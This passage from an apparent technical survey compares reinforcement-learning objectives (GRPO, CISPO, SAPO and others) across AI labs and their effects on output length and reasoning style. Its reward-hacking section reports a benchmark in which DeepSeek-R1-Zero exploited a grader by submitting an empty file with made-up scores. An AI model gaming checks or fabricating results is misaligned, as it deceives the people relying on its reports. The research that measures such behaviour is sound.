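Here $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the sigmoid function, not the spread of the rewards. The temperature $\tau$, which is set separately for right and wrong answers, controls how quickly a token's influence fades. The loss is response-level, as in GRPO and GSPO.

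The next table shows the weights for a token in a correct answer with an advantage of +1. They leave out the division by length, and SAPO's weights use a temperature of 1.

| Token's ratio | GRPO, limit 1.2 | CISPO, upper limit 5 | SAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 1.26 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 0.005 |

SAPO is close to CISPO for moderate changes in a token's probability and close to GRPO for extreme ones. Rare words such as "Wait" should therefore spread faster under SAPO than under GRPO, but not as fast as under CISPO. When a token in a *wrong* answer has become ten times as likely, GRPO and CISPO both push it down strongly, but SAPO barely corrects it.

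On mathematics problems, training with SAPO stayed stable for longer than with the methods the team compared it with, and the resulting models answered more accurately for a similar amount of computation. SAPO also beat GSPO and a GRPO variant in a test on Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that processes images. The developer ran these comparisons itself. They concern accuracy and stability, and don't establish which algorithm Qwen used for its later 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 models.

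### MiniMax: CISPO with a new advantage

MiniMax's *Forge: Scalable Agent RL Framework and Algorithm* names CISPO as the algorithm for M2.5, a model designed largely for agent tasks. Throughout the M2 series, MiniMax kept CISPO's capped weights and token-level loss, with no effective lower limit on the ratio. But it changed the advantage, because one score at the end gives little guidance about a task with thousands of actions. For a token at step $t$ of a task with $T$ steps, the advantage is now

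$$\hat A_{i,t}=\sum_{p=t}^{T}r_p-B_i,$$

where $r_p$ is the reward at step $p$ and $B_i$ is a baseline for the whole attempt. Each token gets credit only for rewards that come at or after its own step. If the model makes a badly formatted tool call at step 5 and loses 0.2 points, the penalty lowers the advantage of everything it wrote up to and including that step. Later tokens are unaffected.

The rewards target behaviour much more directly than M1's correctness reward did. MiniMax penalises language mixing and faulty tool calls, rewards well-structured reasoning steps, and gives a bonus for finishing sooner than a reference time. Two models trained with CISPO could therefore differ a lot in output style and length if only one had these rewards.

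MiniMax's newer M3 may also have used CISPO, but that is a guess. MiniMax says M3 has about 428 billion parameters and learned from text, images and video from the start of training. Its main architectural change is *sparse attention*, which lets the model look back at only part of a long text. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) tests this mechanism against ordinary attention and finds broadly similar performance. Architecture could affect the choice of algorithm, as it may have for M1.

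### ByteDance, Ant Group and other developers

ByteDance has more than one algorithm. *VAPO* (2025), published a few weeks after *DAPO*, brought back PPO's value model but kept DAPO's higher clipping limit and token-level loss. With the same base model, VAPO scored 60.4% on the 2024 AIME, compared with DAPO's 50%. ByteDance's *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025) presents both algorithms as part of its work on stable training.

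A lab can also adopt a rival's algorithm. Tang and colleagues at Ant Group trained their trillion-parameter model, Ring-2.5-1T-Zero, with the CISPO objective, which they credit to MiniMax. They combined it with GRPO's group-based advantage, and in the second stage of training they added GRPO's division by response length. The result keeps CISPO's treatment of rare tokens but averages the loss as GRPO does, so neither name describes it fully.

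Three other Chinese developers used different methods for their 2025 models. Moonshot trained *Kimi K2* with its own squared-error objective, which has no clipping. Zhipu's *GLM-4.5* uses GRPO without the KL penalty. For *MiMo-V2-Flash*, Xiaomi distilled several specialist teachers into one student model using the student's own responses, much as DeepSeek later did for V4.

Labs also borrow methods across national borders. Meta's researchers chose CISPO for their training recipe, along with MiniMax's higher-precision output layer. Open-source libraries make switching easy. In Hugging Face's TRL, for example, a developer can choose between several of these losses by changing one setting.

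| Lab | Model | Date | Algorithm | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4 | June 2026 | GRPO for specialists, then on-policy distillation | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| Qwen | Qwen3-VL | November 2025 | SAPO, in the team's experiments | *Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization* |
| MiniMax | M2.5 | 2026 | CISPO | MiniMax |
| Ant Group | Ring-2.5-1T-Zero | 2026 | CISPO-type objective, with self-distillation between stages | Tang and colleagues |
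| ByteDance | Seed1.5-Thinking | April 2025 | VAPO and DAPO | *Seed1.5-Thinking* |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 | July 2025 | Squared-error objective | *Kimi K2* |
| Zhipu | GLM-4.5 | 2025 | GRPO without a KL penalty | *GLM-4.5* |
| Xiaomi | MiMo-V2-Flash | December 2025 | On-policy distillation from several teachers | *MiMo-V2-Flash* |

### The mismatch between sampling and training software

Many of the recent changes address the mismatch between sampling and training probabilities that had stopped M1's reward from rising. Labs usually sample responses with one program, built for speed, and compute updates with another. Tang and colleagues, for example, sampled with SGLang and computed updates with Megatron.

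One cause is that computers round after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ at the sixteenth decimal place. A graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order depending on how many other responses it is processing. In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny difference can also send a token to a different expert.

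Small errors can add up over a long response. If the training program gave every token in a 10,000-token response a probability 0.1% lower than the sampling program did, its probability for the whole response would be about 22,000 times lower. GSPO's ratio averages over tokens, so errors in opposite directions mostly cancel. But a consistent 0.1% error would put the ratio at 0.999, below Qwen's lower limit of 0.9997, if the old probabilities came from the sampling program.

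DeepSeek's remedy for the routing problem is similar to Qwen's Routing Replay. It makes the training program use the experts chosen during sampling. DeepSeek has done this since its March 2025 update of V3, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* calls it crucial for stability.

V3.2's training also corrected a mismatch caused by *top-p sampling*, which excludes the least likely tokens. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the sampler excludes the last. The first token's chance of being chosen rises to 0.67, but the training program still uses 0.6. Its ratio is then 0.9 although the policy hasn't changed. DeepSeek saves the list of excluded tokens and applies it during training, which brings the ratio back to 1. It found that top-p sampling with this correction also helped the model keep to one language.

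For V4, DeepSeek went further and wrote low-level software that gives bit-for-bit identical results in training and in use. A token's output no longer depends on what else is in the batch. For this, DeepSeek mostly stopped using a common method of splitting large calculations between processors, and optimised the replacement to match its speed in most major cases. During training, V4 samples with the same compressed 4-bit weights that users receive, and the training program computes with equivalent values.

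Ant Group accepts the mismatch and includes it in the importance ratio. DeepSeek also accounts for it, by using the sampling program's probabilities in V3.2's mask. Tang and colleagues report that the mismatch grew as responses became very long. Their fine-tuning on shortened answers made it much smaller, so the next stage of training was more stable.

### How scheduling can bias response length

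The sampling software can also affect which responses are used for training. DeepSeek's computing cluster may interrupt any job at any time. Restarting interrupted responses from scratch would favour short ones, which are more likely to finish. If each 1,000 tokens carried a 1% risk of interruption, a 1,000-token response would finish uninterrupted 99% of the time and a 30,000-token response 74% of the time. *DeepSeek-V4* warns that the model would then learn to write shorter responses. DeepSeek therefore saves every token as the model produces it and resumes an interrupted response from the last one saved.

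MiniMax had a related problem with agent tasks, which can take from seconds to hours. Training on whichever attempts finish first fills the early batches with short, easy tasks and leaves the hard ones for later, which makes updates unstable. Waiting for every task in order leaves processors idle. As a compromise, MiniMax takes finished attempts only from the front of the queue, for example from the oldest 300 of 1,000.

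Both effects could easily look like a length bias in the algorithm. Two labs running the same version of GRPO might get responses of different lengths because one restarts interrupted jobs.

### Where the labs agree and differ

The labs now calculate the importance ratio in more similar ways. DeepSeek, MiniMax and Ant Group all use token ratios, as does SAPO, although DeepSeek also uses GSPO's whole-response ratio in its test for discarding wrong answers. DeepSeek and MiniMax have also stopped dividing the advantage by the spread of the rewards, but Ant Group still normalises within the group.

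The KL penalty is becoming optional. DeepSeek adjusts it by subject, Ant Group used it only in the first stage, and it does not appear in the objectives for SAPO or the M2 series.

Clipping still varies, though SAPO and CISPO share an aim, which is to keep learning from tokens that GRPO would drop.

The labs also differ in how they average the loss, the part of the formula with the clearest experimental effect on response length. SAPO and DeepSeek's V3.2 use a response-level loss, while MiniMax uses a token-level one. Ant Group has used both at different times.

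The labs now disagree most about how to combine skills in one model. DeepSeek trains specialist models separately and merges them by distillation, partly because training on all subjects together had often made models worse at some of them. MiniMax trains on reasoning, programming, agent and general tasks together, and reports that this improves all four. But some of M2's habits probably come from other models, because MiniMax fine-tuned it on outputs from a rotating set of teacher models before reinforcement learning began. In both labs' models, a trait that seems to come from GRPO or CISPO may have come from a teacher model.

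## What released models show about length, style and reward hacking

Released models given the same problems produce outputs that differ greatly in length and recognisably in style. The most useful evidence on reward hacking covers only DeepSeek.

### Tokens used on the same problems

Tang and colleagues compared their Ring-2.5-1T-Zero with MiniMax-M2.7, Qwen3.5-397B, Zhipu's GLM-5.1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 on the AIME from 2024 to 2026. On the problems that all five solved, Ring averaged 6,368 tokens, less than half as many as the other models. Tokenizers differ too little to explain this gap.

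The test suited Ring because its developers had deliberately shortened its reasoning during training. The paper also doesn't specify which of Ring's three modes was tested, although average length varies almost ninefold between them.

The models rank differently on harder problems. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), the source of the figures below, counts tokens on research-level mathematics problems, which the models mostly failed to solve.

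| Model | Average output tokens | Tokens per solved problem (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22,200 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Max | 37,100 | 0.32 |
| Kimi K3 | 48,400 | 1.82 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 58,900 | 6.66 |
| GLM-5.1 | 61,300 | 3.46 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61,800 | 2.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80,300 | 3.03 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro used nearly three times as many tokens as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Dividing the last column by the average shows that both solved about one problem in 38, so almost all the tokens went into failed attempts. These averages therefore mainly measure how long a model continues on a problem it can't solve. A model could do badly on this measure and still be concise on problems it can solve.

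On *GardenBench* (2026), a small set of tests designed to run daily, models from Alibaba and Moonshot used more output tokens than American models did. Kimi K2 averaged over 3,000 tokens and Claude Fable 5 under 1,000, with similar accuracy. But long outputs are not unique to Chinese labs' models. Command A+, from the Canadian company Cohere, produced by far the longest, averaging over 10,000 tokens and getting 47% right.

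In an older comparison, *Formula-One Prompting* (2026) tested a DeepSeek model and two Qwen models on 18 cryptography problems with four kinds of prompt. With the plainest prompt, DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 4,027 tokens, Qwen3-30B 9,768 and Qwen3-235B 9,909. With the other prompts, DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged at most 4,789 tokens and the Qwen models at least 8,360. Eighteen problems is a small sample, and the averages include wrong answers. Many models of this generation can also run with or without extended reasoning, and a difference in mode could produce a gap this large.

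Still, a model that is wordy on one kind of problem seems likely to be wordy on others, and something in its training or architecture must account for that. *Beyond Accuracy* divides each model's token count by the amount of work a problem requires, such as the number of conditions it has to check. On one logic benchmark, 25 models ranged from 13.7 to 127 tokens per unit of work, a ninefold spread. The paper also ranks 14 open-weight models on each of four benchmarks. The median correlation between two benchmarks' rankings was 0.73 for tokens per unit of work and 0.34 for accuracy.

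A model's token use can change without a new base model or architecture. In July 2026, DeepSeek released an update of V4 Flash, a smaller model in the V4 family. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests models, found that the update used about 206 million output tokens on its Intelligence Index, 12% fewer than the previous version's 234 million. Scores rose on every test in the index. According to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, DeepSeek hasn't disclosed how the new fine-tuning differed from the old. The change could have come from different data, a length penalty, a different algorithm or a combination.

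Token totals like these are comparable only within one version of the index, because a different set of tests would give a different total for the same model. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1, which combines nine evaluations.

### Telling models apart by their reasoning

Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Your thoughts tell who you are*, tested whether a classifier could identify a model from its reasoning text. They collected 24,444 reasoning texts from 12 open models on mathematics, science and programming questions. For each pair of models, an annotator model compared two answers to the same question and described how the reasoning differed. It then looked for those features in other answers, and a simple statistical classifier used the results to predict which model had written each text. When the classifier was wrong, the annotator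 compared the misclassified pair and proposed more features.

The classifier was right 80–100% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, when the two models differed substantially in size, base model or subject specialisation. Its features are in plain language, so a reader can see how the models differ.

One of these features distinguished a ByteDance model from a Qwen model. On MATH-500, a subset of MATH, ByteDance's Seed-Coder-8B-Reasoning wrote a Python function to solve the problem in 20% of cases, even when the question contained no code, and then worked through the function's execution by hand. Qwen3-8B used code-based reasoning in only 2% of cases. In all of these, the question included code for a diagram, and the model only read the information it needed from that code. ByteDance had fine-tuned Seed-Coder's reasoning entirely on programming data, which explains this habit much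 more directly than any property of a policy update.

Models built on the same base were harder to tell apart, even when they came from different labs. Chen and colleagues give the example of QwQ-32B, from Qwen, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning a Qwen base model on R1's outputs. If a lab's algorithm strongly affected style, these two should have been easier to distinguish, so the shared base model seems to have mattered more. This is weak evidence about GRPO, though, because the distilled model had no reinforcement learning of its own.

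Models from the same lab can also differ. Qwen3-14B and QwQ-32B both correctly answered about 98% of a set of questions about Python programs, but Qwen3-14B spent more steps running the code on example inputs, while QwQ-32B spent more on analysing the inputs and how they affected the result. In its basic form, the classifier could tell Qwen3-0.6B from Qwen3-32B with 80–93% accuracy, although Qwen had used the larger model to teach the smaller one. It was less accurate when the models were closer in size.

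On the hardest questions, the classifier often could not identify a model just from which features were present, but it did better when it was also given how often each feature occurred. Models may therefore share most of their reasoning strategies and differ mainly in how often they use each one. An algorithm could plausibly cause that kind of difference.

A reward can also produce a visible habit. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus repeatedly checked that its answer was in the required format, sometimes after it had settled on the answer. Chen and colleagues point out that reward programs give credit only for answers they can extract. Such a habit would earn reward under GRPO, DAPO, GSPO or CISPO.

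Chen and colleagues don't claim to have found the causes of these differences, because most of the developers had not published their full training recipes. The models could also differ in ways other than the one under study. The annotator might miss features, since it stops once it has found enough to tell two models apart.

### Reward hacking in two models with the same base

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks that they could complete honestly or by taking a shortcut. The models worked as agents with a command line, a Python interpreter and access to files. Their tasks included searching logs, building data pipelines and speeding up programs. Of the four labs, only DeepSeek had models in the test.

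In one task, the agent had to train a machine-learning model and report its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checking program, found that the program never loaded the trained model, and submitted an empty file along with made-up scores. The visible check accepted the submission, but a hidden check recomputed the results and exposed the exploit.

The most informative comparison is between DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero, which share an architecture and pretraining. V3 exploited the tasks in 0.6% of runs (95% confidence interval 0.1–2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0–18.5%). The two models completed similar shares of the tasks (77.8% and 81.2%), so a large difference in ability is unlikely to explain the gap.

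Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks, which required more honest work but offered the same shortcuts. Exploitation rose in all 13 models, including these:

| Model | Standard tasks (%) | Harder tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| o3 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9 | 22.3 |

R1-Zero also had the higher rate in each of the four task families, with 12.1–15.8% against V3's 0.4–0.8%. These family rates are weaker evidence than the overall gap. The test had at most about 70 scored runs per family for each model, so a single exploit would give a rate of at least about 1.4%, and V3's lower rates can't be simple shares of the runs.

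Thaman identified exploits by applying fixed rules to the record of each run. A manual check of 50 flagged runs found three false alarms, and a check of 50 unflagged runs found no missed exploits. Errors on this scale couldn't explain a gap of 13 percentage points.

Thaman calls the comparison strong evidence that training dominated by reinforcement learning goes with more reward hacking, but not a test of reinforcement learning alone. The survey *DeepSeek* (2025) describes V3's later training as supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, while R1-Zero had only reinforcement learning. The two models therefore differ in how much reinforcement learning they had, which tasks and rewards it used, and whether they were fine-tuned on examples.

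These results don't suggest that GRPO makes a model hack more than another algorithm would. DeepSeek had introduced GRPO before it released V3, so it probably used GRPO for both models. If so, the 23-fold difference in their hacking rates arose without a change of algorithm. R1-Zero's rate is also statistically compatible with that of OpenAI's o3, whose training algorithm OpenAI has not published.

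The rates also depend on the test environment. Thaman made exploits harder by restricting access to files, protecting the checking programs and verifying intermediate steps. Across all models, the exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success barely changed. If two labs measure hacking in different environments, the gap between their reported rates could easily be larger than the real difference between their models.

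### Why a difference between labs doesn't identify the algorithm

Suppose one lab's model uses twice as many tokens as another's. The ratio $R$ is then 2, and we can split it into two factors:

$$R=A\times B.$$

Suppose one model's responses are twice as long as another's. That ratio is $A \times B = 2$, where $A$ is the effect of the algorithm and $B$ is the combined effect of everything else that differs. The ratio would be the same if the algorithm doubled the length ($A=2$, $B=1$), had no effect ($A=1$, $B=2$), or even halved the length while the other differences quadrupled it ($A=1/2$, $B=4$).

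If each lab always uses its own algorithm, testing more models from the same two labs would give a better estimate of $R$, but $A$ and $B$ would still change together. A more precise benchmark has the same limit. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of whether reasoning texts reveal what influenced an answer, ran models from all four labs with the same temperature and token limits. That removes differences in how the researchers ran the models, but not in how the labs trained them.

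$B$ covers the base model, training data, reward, and any length penalties or distillation from other models, all of which can affect behaviour.

Some of these choices also depend on the algorithm. MiniMax, for instance, stopped repetitive responses early because its token-level loss had contributed to garbled endings. Adjusting for early stopping would remove part of the algorithm's effect, so it isn't always clear what a fair comparison should hold fixed.

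Released models pose a similar problem for research on how reward hacking develops, because earlier reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards could hide or alter the hacking that a new experiment is meant to produce. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) used models from late 2024 because major developers made this kind of training standard after DeepSeek-R1. A researcher who trains a current Qwen model with GRPO or CISPO is testing the new algorithm on top of whatever training the model already had.

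### Two models trained with CISPO

The factor $B$ can be large even when two models share an algorithm, as with MiniMax-M2.7 and Ring-2.5-1T-Zero. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) covers M2 to M2.7 and names CISPO as the algorithm for the series. Ring's objective is also a form of CISPO.

Yet M2.7 used more than twice as many tokens as Ring on the AIME problems that both solved. Tang and colleagues also had a judge model compare the two models' reasoning texts in pairs for clarity on all 90 problems, and it usually picked Ring's.

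| | Ring-2.5-1T-Zero | MiniMax-M2.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters used per token | 63 billion | About 10 billion |
| Before reinforcement learning | No worked examples in the first stage; later a restart from its own shortened answers | Fine-tuning on reasoning mixed with actions and their results |
| Training tasks | Mathematics | Reasoning, programming, agent tasks and general questions |
| Reward | Correct answer and format | Task performance, intermediate behaviour and completion time |
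| Loss averaging | Token-level, then response-level | Token-level |
| Control of length | Shortest correct answers for fine-tuning; separate token limits by difficulty | Bonus for finishing sooner |

MiniMax's bonus depends on elapsed time. An agent can save time by running several tools at once without writing fewer tokens, so the bonus doesn't necessarily reward short reasoning. Ring's fine-tuning, by contrast, directly removed unnecessary text. This difference probably explains much of the gap, but the comparison can't separate its effect from those of the other factors in the table.

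Ring's later training averaged the loss at the response level, and the choice of averaging method clearly affected length in controlled experiments. If averaging counts as part of the algorithm, Ring and M2.7 arguably used different algorithms. So the comparison shows only that models can differ at least twofold in length while sharing CISPO's treatment of importance ratios and clipping.

The test settings also seem to have mattered. MiniMax reports 94.2% accuracy for M2.7 on the 2026 AIME, while Tang and colleagues list 89.8%. A different token limit or sampling method might explain the gap, and either could also change response length.

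Labs that have used different algorithms can also produce models with similar output lengths. On the research-level mathematics problems, the output lengths of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 were within 5% of one another. DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot have published different training methods, but Zhipu and Moonshot described theirs for earlier versions and may have changed them since, so this comparison is looser than the one between Ring and M2.7.

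### How large an algorithm's effect could be

Measurements of released models can still put rough limits on the effect of an algorithm, as long as we make an assumption about $B$. If the other differences change length by at most a factor of $k$ in either direction, then

$$\frac{R}{k}\le A\le kR.$$

On the cryptography problems, Qwen3-235B used 2.46 times as many tokens as DeepSeek-V3.1. If everything else changed length by at most a factor of two ($k=2$), the algorithm's effect would be a factor of 1.2 to 4.9, so it would explain at least part of the gap. With $k=3$, the range is 0.8 to 7.4, which includes no effect. A threefold effect from everything else is quite plausible, because the CISPO pair suggests a factor of at least 2 and Ring's modes differ by a factor of almost 9 with the same weights.

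DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 give a more useful limit because their outputs were so close in length. With $k=3$, the difference between their training algorithms could have changed length by at most about a factor of 3 in either direction. A tenfold effect would have needed the other differences to cancel it almost exactly. That could happen by chance in one pair, but it would be unlikely to happen in every comparison between labs. The limit applies only to hard mathematics, and only if both labs used their published methods.

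No similar limit is possible for reward hacking, because Thaman's benchmark includes no models from Qwen, MiniMax or ByteDance. Thaman suggests testing the open-weight Qwen3 models next. That would show whether reinforcement learning is associated with more hacking in another model family, but a difference between Qwen's and DeepSeek's rates would again reflect every difference between the models, not just the algorithm.

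Comparisons of released models are better for disproving simple claims about the algorithms than for confirming them. CISPO does not always make models long-winded, since Ring was the most concise of the five models on the AIME. A lab's algorithm also does not seem to determine reasoning style, because Qwen3-14B and QwQ-32B, which come from the same lab, were not much harder to tell apart than models from different labs.

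They can also show which differences are worth testing in a controlled experiment. The gap in hacking rates between V3 and R1-Zero is a good candidate because it is large and the two models share a base. DeepSeek could save copies of a model throughout training and test each for hacking, which would show whether the rate rises gradually with reinforcement learning or jumps when the reward or data changes. For style, researchers could run an easier test on models in *ReasonOps* (2026), which include QwQ-32B and two models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs, one built on Llama and the other on Qwen. If the two R1-trained models reason alike, R1's influence is strong. If the Qwen-based one is closer to QwQ-32B, the base model matters more. Either result would help researchers decide what to hold fixed when they compare the algorithms directly.
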